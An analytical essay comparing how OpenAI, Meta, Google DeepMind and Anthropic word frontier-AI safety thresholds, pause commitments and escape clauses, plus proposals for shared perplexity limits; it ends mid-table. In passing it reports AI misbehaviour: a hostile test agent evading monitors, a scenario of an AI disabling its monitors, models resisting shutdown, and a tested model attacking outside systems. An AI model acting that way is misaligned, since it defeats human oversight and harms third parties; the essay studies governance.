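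A Safeguards Report is the main document in that judgment. OpenAI prepares one in roughly four steps:

1. List the plausible ways in which the proposed deployment could lead to severe harm.
2. Choose safeguards against each.
3. Decide how to measure each safeguard, and how well it has to work.
4. Assess the risk that remains.

OpenAI tests safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models separately. For malicious users, it might measure how much effort a red team needs to get past the model's refusals. For a misaligned model, it might train a deliberately hostile AI agent and measure how many of its harmful actions the monitors catch. This approach replaced the 2023 method of repeating the capability tests on the model with its safeguards on, which OpenAI now calls flawed. A model that refuses every test question would do well under the old method, even if an attacker could easily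 persuade it to answer.

The report then goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend deployment or ask for more testing. If it finds the safeguards inadequate, it can suggest better ones or a different form of deployment. The options OpenAI lists do not include a recommendation to abandon the model.

The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone they designate, appoints its members for one-year terms and can accept any remaining risk. As under the 2023 rules, this person can decide without the group, and the board can reverse the decision.

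OpenAI applied these rules to Astra in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities, and it paused some training that month. On 1 September it designated the model Critical. In the same post it set out the safeguards a model at this level needs and said it believed Astra's were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

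### How OpenAI is replacing them

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) calls this a rewrite of the company's main safety document. OpenAI already had a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with Californian and European law. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its own practices, which sometimes go further than the law requires.

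OpenAI was still working on the new framework in late September, but it has described much of what it wants to change. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards for each stage. OpenAI contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protection against large-scale misuse when it releases them.

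The 2025 rules depend on a finding about capability, and the strictest ones apply only at Critical. Under the September proposal, every frontier training run would need a written argument for safety, regardless of the model's scores. If OpenAI adopts this as a firm rule, it will have a stricter condition for training than most of the companies that promised to halt, even though OpenAI is committed to continuing with mitigations. The proposal currently consists of guidelines, which OpenAI expects to change.

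### Meta's two frameworks, level by level

In April 2026 Meta replaced the framework that contained its "stop development" level with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which keeps the same three levels but changes the response at each.

| Level | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Critical: response | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| Critical: what puts a model there | It would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment | The same, or continued development could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario |
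| Critical: access | A small number of experts | Tighter controls on access to the weights, overseen by senior managers |
| High: response | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| High: what puts a model there | It gave significant uplift towards a scenario, but not enough for anyone to carry one out | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario |
| High: access | A core research team | Tighter controls on access to the weights, and security protections |
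| Moderate: response | Release | Deploy |
| Moderate: what puts a model there | It gave no significant uplift | It could not substantially contribute to any scenario |
| Moderate: access | Depended on the type of release | Depends on the type of release |

Meta has changed the label at the high risk level but kept the rule mostly the same. Under both versions, it can release a model once mitigations reduce the risk to moderate.

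At the critical level, "develop with mitigations" mostly refers to what happens after a stop. Meta explains that the security necessary at this level, including strict limits on who can reach the weights, is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because developers need a larger team to work with the model. If Meta applies that security, ordinary development has to stop. Meta will continue only once it has completed its risk assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

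There are two ways around this. The table of responses allows development to proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", a looser standard than the "moderate or lower" in Meta's explanation. Meta also kept the 2025 proviso that it would secure the weights only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The proviso matters more now because, if strict security is what makes ordinary development impossible, deciding that such security is commercially impracticable removes one of the reasons to stop.

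In other respects the new version is stricter. In 2025 a model could reach the critical level only through what it would do in deployment. A model can now reach it through what might happen during training, and Meta has to show only that the model could contribute substantially to a scenario, not that the scenario would be impossible without it. Meta has also added loss of control to its list of catastrophic risks. In one of the new scenarios, an AI system disables its monitors to pursue its objectives, which could happen without any outside user.

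Meta's definition of its risk levels is still circular. Meta says the levels describe risk before mitigation, yet one route to the critical level depends on whether Meta can mitigate the risk. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the level, and the Chief AI Officer also supervises the Director and approves deployment. Meta promises to publish a report with each frontier release explaining its ratings and its reasons for going ahead, so outsiders will be able to examine its argument, but only after the model is released.

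### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to a pure version of continuing with mitigations. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, has no response labelled "stop". Its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, cover misuse (CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and the use of AI to speed up or automate AI research. The requirements at these levels depend on what Google DeepMind wants to do next.

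| Threshold reached | Further development | Internal deployment | External deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Adequate security | Adequate security | Adequate security and an acceptable residual risk |
| AI research | Adequate security | Adequate security, and an acceptable residual risk if the deployment is high-risk | Adequate security and an acceptable residual risk |

Under these rules, Google DeepMind can keep training a model, however capable, as long as it considers the weights secure. The reasoning is straightforward for misuse, since people outside the company can't misuse a model they can't reach, and Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions enough to handle the risk from its own staff.

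Google DeepMind considers security adequate if it reaches the level the company recommends on a scale from the research organisation RAND. The strictest recommendation, level 4, applies to a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost. But Google DeepMind can also judge lower security adequate, for instance if other companies protect similar models to the same level, or if the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

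The case for continuing is weakest for harm that begins inside the company. OpenAI and Meta both require safeguards during development at their highest level, while Google DeepMind requires only security. Securing the model's weights would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, in which a model being tested internally attacked someone else's systems. Google DeepMind's rules would cover such a test only if the company classed it as a high-risk internal deployment.

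Google DeepMind does start early, however, by setting "alert thresholds" below its critical levels. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. If they find the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include resetting the alert.

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are significant but not severe. One applies to a model with enough situational awareness, and enough ability to evade basic oversight, that Google DeepMind cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. The company periodically assesses such a model for misalignment risk, including the risk from internal use, and adds safeguards such as monitoring its written reasoning if the assessment shows they are needed.

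### "Stop unless mitigated" and "proceed only if mitigated"

As written, the rules for halting and for continuing are nearly the same. Suppose a model has crossed a threshold. Let *M* mean that adequate mitigations are in place, and *P* that the developer proceeds.

- "Stop unless mitigated" means that without *M* there is no *P*: ¬*M* → ¬*P*.
- "Proceed only if mitigated" means that *P* requires *M*: *P* → *M*.

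The two statements are logically equivalent because each is the contrapositive of the other. Both forbid a developer from proceeding without adequate mitigations, and both allow, but do not require, it to proceed with them. Meta could have used either its 2025 label or its 2026 label for the same rule.

The equivalence holds only if *M* and *P* mean the same in both rules. Google DeepMind's misuse rule is weaker than Meta's because its *P* covers external deployment but not further training, for which the rule requires only security. Someone who wants a permanent stop may believe that *M* can never be true of a sufficiently capable model, in which case either rule would permanently forbid proceeding. The disagreement is then about whether adequate mitigations are possible, and rewording the commitment won't settle it.

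The wording matters more while nobody knows whether *M* is true, which can last for months. A company that has promised to stop is expected to pause first and investigate afterwards, while one that has promised mitigations is more likely to keep training while its staff work on them. Somebody has to decide to change course in either case, and when people are busy or cannot agree, the company carries on as it was. Read strictly, "only if" also forbids training in the meantime, but "develop with mitigations" is easier to read loosely than "stop development".

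OpenAI already pauses work by default on a small scale. When its monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule is tolerable because pausing one job causes little disruption. Applying it to a whole training run would be close to what advocates of halting want.

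The default also affects who bears the burden of proof. People who want to resume training after a stop must show that the safeguards work, but if training is still going, the people who are worried must show that the safeguards fail, perhaps against colleagues who know the system better. OpenAI's September proposal would put the burden on those who want to continue, without using the word "stop". Google DeepMind varies the burden by capability. It treats a model below all its thresholds as acceptable without further argument, but at a critical level it wants a safety case before external deployment.

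The standard of proof matters at least as much. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, thought the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework handled the relation between tests and mitigations better than the first. But he complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that its sections on safeguards generally didn't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Its phrase "sufficiently minimize" could mean a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe or one in a hundred. Google DeepMind asks for an "acceptable" risk and describes its approach as "balancing safety with innovation". It also considers what other public models can already do. OpenAI can adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones.

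xAI's rule differs in kind because it relies on test scores, which anyone with access to the model and the questions could check. But the share of dangerous questions that a model refuses is not a probability of harm, since a determined attacker may need only one good answer.

A company with a demanding standard for mitigations could therefore wait longer than one that promises to stop but then accepts weak evidence for resuming. The length of the wait depends largely on whether safeguards hold up against real attackers and misaligned models. If they clearly do, a stop would be short under either rule. If nobody can tell, the company has to keep the model on hold under a strict standard but can proceed under a vague one.

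The company makes the final decision in either case. At Google DeepMind, the "appropriate governance function" determines whether the risk is acceptable, and at Meta, the Chief AI Officer approves the deployment. When OpenAI replaced its 2023 rules, it left the final decision below board level to its chief executive.

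## The case for stopping only if competitors do the same

When one company halts AI development, other developers' models still pose a risk to the public. Some people therefore argue that a company should stop only if its competitors also stop or are too far behind to take its place. Anthropic moved to this position in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and kept it through version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

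Anthropic describes pausing as a collective action problem. Its earlier policy committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. Anthropic argues that if it paused to build safeguards while others kept training and releasing models with weak ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Anthropic would also lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe than if it had never paused. It says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

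Total risk does depend on all developers, but that alone doesn't justify a company's stopping only if its competitors do. Competitors must also be close enough to take the lead and unwilling to slow down when they see a careful company stop. The careful company must also do more good by staying at the frontier than its models do harm. A company is badly placed to judge this about itself, and several rivals could each conclude that they do more good than harm. Anthropic may also overstate what it would lose by stopping. A company that stops training stronger models can still study the ones it has, so its safety research would fall behind only gradually.

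Even if the argument is right, it is only an argument against stopping alone. It gives a company no reason to continue when no competitor is close behind, or when the other leading developers are ready to stop too.

### Escape clauses before 2026

Developers first dealt with this problem through escape clauses, which let a company relax its own requirements if competitors do not meet similar ones. METR's 2023 proposal included a demanding version, which Holden Karnofsky quotes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. This clause would let a developer continue scaling if it believed that the risks from other developers were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. It would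 also keep working with governments on immediate limits for all developers, including itself.

OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025, which allows it to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. That last condition would still allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards a lot if the other developer had almost none.

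In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic made all of its commitments conditional in principle in 2024, when it widened an exception to cover competitors without equivalent safeguards. Before version 3.0, Anthropic started with strict requirements that it could lower if competitors fell short, whereas it now starts with looser ones and promises more only if competitors are careful or it has a clear lead.

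The two arrangements could produce the same behaviour if everyone knew what every company was doing. But evidence about competitors is usually poor, and then the arrangements lead to different behaviour. A company that can't tell how careful its rivals are has no grounds for relaxing its precautions under the old rule, and no obligation to tighten them under the new one.

### What Anthropic will do regardless of competitors

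Anthropic now keeps one list of mitigations it plans to carry out whatever other companies do, and another of mitigations it thinks the whole industry would have to carry out to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. It promises to argue for the mitigations on the second list and to use them in planning, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

| Threshold in version 3.4 | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
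|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve the existing ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights |
| A model can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | A similar argument covering well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND level 4 |
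| AI systems have enough access and ability that they could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe | Describe the systems' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the overall risk in published reports | A strong argument that the systems will not do so |
| AI fully automates or dramatically accelerates the work of top research teams | Finish ambitious security research projects, log and analyse all critical AI development, test alignment and safeguards, and publish reports with outside review | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, the company's own staff up to the chief executive, and the models' own goals |

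The gap between the two lists widens as the danger increases. In the first row, Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendation continuously. In the last, it expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but doesn't guarantee that AI this advanced will be safe. The old policy required Anthropic to make an affirmative case for safety once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Williams and Freund note that the new policy replaces this requirement with a recommendation that applies at a higher threshold. They also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to carry out even its own plan.

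Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says these are not hard commitments, but that it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't achieve it. A risk report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from the company's models and explains whether their benefits justify it.

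The rules for risk reports preserve part of METR's old escape clause. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies continuing partly by arguing that its marginal contribution is small, it must compare its models and mitigations with those of competitors. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors. METR had wanted a developer to exhaust its advocacy efforts before continuing, but Anthropic only has to report on its efforts.

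### When Anthropic promises to delay

Appendix A of the policy describes three situations in which Anthropic's conduct depends on its competitors. It promises a delay in the first two.

| Scenario | Condition | Promise | Delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
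| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that all competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better mitigation, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

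These conditions follow closely from the collective action argument. Anthropic can wait without letting a less careful company take the lead if it is clearly ahead or if every serious competitor is also careful. But the first promise, to wait while it is clearly ahead, lasts only as long as the lead does. If Anthropic were six months ahead and needed two years to show that its model was safe, it would be free to proceed when the six months ran out.

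The second promise applies only if Anthropic has good evidence about every competitor near the frontier, so one careless company cancels it. If that company is also close behind, neither promise of delay applies. This situation led Anthropic to change its policy, so the omission is deliberate, but it means Anthropic has promised nothing about delay in the circumstances it considers most dangerous. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in.

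Both promises also cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated AI research, the last one in the list of mitigations. A model could help a team develop a new biological weapon without being covered by either promise.

Anthropic has had trouble defining this threshold. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.4 gives two ways to reach it. The first is that Anthropic's models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the work. The second also requires that automation is plausibly a substantial cause and that the trend will plausibly lead to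 still faster progress.

Doubling the rate is a demanding standard because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, developers use three times as much computation and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Version 3.4 also excludes cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but only offset a slowdown from other causes. Automation could therefore do a large share of the research without triggering Appendix A, unless the models could replace the whole research staff.

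The three scenarios and the promises attached to them did not change between February and July. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause. In version 3.4, it says it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where Appendix A does not apply.

The other revisions mostly concern oversight and definitions. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to demand an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons from those that could do far more damage than COVID-19 to those that could be about as destructive as the pandemic. Version 3.4 narrowed access to the completely unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, and required Anthropic to disclose when it has removed material from the public version.

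### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and had pushed for the change for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that the old policy would have come to impose requirements Anthropic could not meet. People understood it to require protecting model weights against state-backed attackers at the next capability levels, which Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the company's work so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

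RAND's assessment supports him at the top of its scale, since it calls level 5 security "currently not possible". In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining its higher levels to be easy to comply with, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

A halt might still be worthwhile if it persuaded governments and other companies to act. Karnofsky doubts that it would, because there is a wide "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but can't show that it is high either. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it was in this zone. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Karnofsky expects that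 if a company stopped at this point, most people would see it as a false alarm. He accepts that stopping unilaterally could someday be the best way to raise the alarm, but he does not want to promise it.

He also rejects the idea that companies are trapped in a race they would all like to leave. He believes some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. If an industry-wide pause did look possible, he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems.

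More generally, Karnofsky wants a policy to achieve as much safety as it can for each unit of "business pain". Burdensome requirements that achieve little can take safety staff away from more important work, encourage people to satisfy only the letter of a rule, and turn colleagues against safety measures altogether. He says he felt pressure under the old policy to find that models were below the thresholds. A critic who gives no weight to a company's profits could accept much of this argument, because it concerns the effects on safety work.

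He cites as positive evidence that Anthropic made its models much harder to jailbreak for help with biological weapons. That took cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he doubts it would have happened without something like the old policy. He thinks the policy worked mainly because everyone knew that the company had publicly adopted the goal and that the goal was within reach. By analogy, he expects a runner trying for a personal record to run a better race than one trying for a world record. The roadmap is supposed to set goals that are similarly within reach.

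This is plausible, but the jailbreak work doesn't show whether it's true, because Anthropic had both a public goal and a rule against proceeding without the safeguards. Nobody can say how much the goal would have achieved by itself. Karnofsky calls the strength of the new incentive an open question.

Anthropic could have kept the old policy and invoked its escape clause when needed. Karnofsky thought this defensible, but he expected two incompatible plans to confuse staff. He also doubted that invoking the clause would alarm anybody, and thought other developers would learn that a company can drop such commitments once they become inconvenient. He preferred to tell regulators early that, in his view, companies will not keep risks low by themselves and governments can't leave the matter to them.

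### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later viewed it more favourably. Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, doing so without adequate safeguards would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. A pause would also have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously. They don't expect the same reaction to a risk report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and goes ahead anyway. They were less troubled by this than other critics were, because they had doubted that Anthropic would pause and knew about the escape clause.

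They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports and roadmaps. If, as Anthropic argues, the problem is one of collective action and existing regulation is inadequate, they think the company should be campaigning harder for stronger rules. They add that Anthropic could have promised more on its own without giving up much, for example by committing to minimum staffing for its safety goals or to board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

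Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. Williams and Freund criticised version 3.0 for requiring an outside review only under narrow conditions. Anthropic later gave its Trust the power to request one, which partly addresses this criticism.

They approve of the attention to models that Anthropic uses only internally, which can be dangerous before any release. The company also kept its existing safeguards, and its promise to match other developers' better mitigations could encourage safer competition.

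They reach their overall judgment by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, falling behind other developers. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to claim its marginal risk was small even when it was not. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that a company will not honour.

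That comparison is persuasive to anyone who had already concluded that Anthropic would not pause, but less so to someone who thought it might. The new policy also doesn't remove the temptation they identify in the escape clause, because Anthropic can still justify going ahead by arguing that its marginal risk is small, although it now needs the approval of its board and the Trust if it relies heavily on that argument.

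### The proposal for agreed limits

If companies will stop only together, one of them has to propose terms, as Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI did on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes evolving limits on how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence, as a starting point for shared safety standards. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on these limits. They still consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

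*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary, dismisses this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The second principle does resemble the rule many companies already have, to proceed only with adequate mitigations. Unlike that rule, it would have developers agree on the thresholds, so a company waiting at one would know that its rivals had promised to wait there too.

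Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already proposed that developers commit to shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower scores are better. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model gives the token that actually comes next a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 5 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

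He also published figures for OpenAI's own models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the average loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. A limit set 0.04 below OpenAI's latest score would have taken nearly two years to reach at the old rate and would take about three months at the new one. Companies that want limits of this kind therefore have little time to agree on them.

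Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. He considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which any complete scheme would have to make up for. Loss describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. A limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, and Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that this has alignment problems of its own.

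OpenAI's history supports Kaplan on this point. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica gives their general capability scores as 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

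A limit on perplexity could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52 percent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to them, especially if the limit led companies to put all their effort into other kinds of training.

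*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) considers a simple version of the idea, in which companies train no models with lower perplexity for at least a few months. It shows how easily a company could cheat. A very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to any word containing that letter. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss subtler ones. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods without using them, then advance very quickly if the limit was lifted or someone broke it. Further training might even turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, in which case the limit would not prevent the self-improvement that worries Kaplan.

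Larsen and colleagues nevertheless think the limit would do more good than harm, since it would gain time and companies could tighten the standard later. Their support depends on a reasonable third party judging whether companies comply, and Pachocki did not name one. Anthropic similarly thinks the best way to implement its own recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

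## Whether the threat of a stop pushes thresholds toward extreme outcomes

AI companies write their own thresholds and bear the consequences when a model crosses one. If crossing a threshold means stopping development, a company has a reason to set it so high that its models will rarely reach it. Models that are dangerous, but not extremely so, would then get no special precautions, so the promise to stop could make people less safe. A company that only has to add safeguards can more easily accept a lower threshold and take precautions sooner.

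The threat of a stop can push thresholds toward extreme outcomes even when everyone acts in good faith. The people who write a threshold choose among several reasonable definitions of danger, and they may see more merit in the one least likely to shut down their main project.

### An example with invented numbers

In this example with invented figures, a company must choose one of three thresholds for its next few models. It estimates a 60 percent chance of crossing the lowest, 20 percent for the middle one and 2 percent for the extreme one. The higher the threshold, the more dangerous the models it will release without special precautions, and the more it expects to lose from accidents, lawsuits and departing customers. It expects to lose nothing with the lowest threshold, $1 billion with the middle one and $3 billion with the extreme one.

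If *p* is the chance of crossing the threshold, *C* the cost of crossing it and *L* the expected loss, the company's expected total cost is *pC* + *L*.

| Threshold | Chance of crossing | Expected loss | Total if crossing costs $0.5 billion in mitigations | Total if crossing costs $20 billion in a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 60% | $0 | **$0.3 billion** | $12 billion |
| Middle | 20% | $1 billion | $1.1 billion | $5 billion |
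| Extreme | 2% | $3 billion | $3.01 billion | **$3.4 billion** |

The lowest threshold is cheapest if the company only has to add mitigations, and the extreme one is cheapest if it has to stop. More generally, the lowest is cheapest when crossing costs less than $2.5 billion, the middle one from there to about $11 billion, and the extreme one above that. Expensive mitigations can therefore push a threshold upward too, even if nobody has promised to stop.

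The result depends on who pays for the harm. The table counts only the company's own losses, but a catastrophe would mostly hurt other people. If the company had to pay ten times as much, its expected losses would be $0, $10 billion and $30 billion, from the lowest threshold to the highest. The lowest threshold would then be the cheapest even if a stop cost $20 billion, with a total expected cost of $12 billion, compared with $14 billion and $30.4 billion for the other two.

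Which threshold is cheapest also depends on whether the company expects to keep its promise to stop. If it thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that it would stop, and that breaking its promise would cost nothing, the expected cost of crossing falls to $2 billion, and the lowest and strictest threshold is again the cheapest.

### How companies word their thresholds

A company can make a threshold harder to cross by requiring a larger harm. OpenAI sets its threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost, and acknowledges that it chose a high bar. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares companies' thresholds with each other and with the law. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion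 in damage. The paper also cites an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, so a single cyberattack that met OpenAI's threshold could do as much damage as several months of cybercrime worldwide.

Anthropic sets no figure but uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Meta requires effects to be large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.

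A company can also require the model to contribute more to the harm. OpenAI's High threshold for biology requires "meaningful" help to a novice, and Anthropic's threshold for known weapons requires "significant" help to someone with basic technical training. Meta's 2025 test for its critical level is much more demanding because the model must "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Read literally, that test would almost never be met when competitors have similarly capable models, however dangerous the models became, because an attacker who lost access to one could use another.

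Where a threshold falls depends heavily on what the company compares its model with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Amazon uses other research and tools publicly available now. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a fixed year guards against risk creep but may become too inflexible as the world changes.

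Finally, a company can decide that a risk should have no threshold at all. Meta included a catastrophic outcome in its 2025 framework only if it met four criteria:

- **Plausible:** Meta can identify a causal path to the outcome and simulate at least one scenario along it.
- **Catastrophic:** the effects would be large-scale and devastating.
- **Net new:** nobody can currently bring about the outcome at that scale, for that cost or with those attackers, using existing tools and resources.
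- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the effects at once, or could not feasibly prevent them once the outcome had occurred.

OpenAI adopted a similar list two months later, crediting Meta's framework as an influence, and added that the ability must be measurable. It also defined "net new" as new compared with a world without frontier AI. Meta made a similar clarification in 2026. Without it, "existing tools" could include dangerous models already on the market.

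These criteria keep a framework manageable, but they exclude some serious risks. Meta uses other safety processes for catastrophes that unfold gradually. OpenAI has no High or Critical threshold for models that can copy themselves and resist shutdown, or for models that help with nuclear weapons. It puts both in a research category while it studies them further. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. In 2025 it said that such abilities might need one, but it had not worked out where to set the threshold, and it dropped the category in February 2026.

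### Skills and outcomes

OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds describe what a model can do. To cross Google DeepMind's threshold, as of September 2025, a model must provide enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

They show how to calculate expected harm. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year (*N*), the probability that an attempt succeeds (*P*) and the harm from each success (*h*). They do this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds:

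Added harm = (*N* × *P* × *h*, with AI) − (*N* × *P* × *h*, without AI)

They then adjust the result for how the company releases the model. Access through a public online service counts as 1, restricted access counts as less, and openly released weights can count as more.

In another invented example, criminals attempt a certain attack 1,000 times a year, 1 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $10 million, for a total of $100 million. A new model raises attempts to 3,000 and the success rate to 2 percent, which adds $500 million and brings the total to $600 million. If restricted access multiplies the added cost by 0.2 and open release multiplies it by 2, the model adds $100 million when only vetted customers can use it and $1 billion when anyone can download it.

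An outcome-based threshold is closer to what people care about, but it gives the company more room to decide whether a model has crossed it. The company chooses the release plan and estimates every number in the formula, while a threshold based on skill leaves fewer numbers to argue about. Anterola and colleagues had to assume most of the formula's numbers and describe their results as illustrations.

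### What Meta changed in 2026

Meta replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute" in much of its 2026 framework, and it rewrote the scenarios as well.

| Scenario | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
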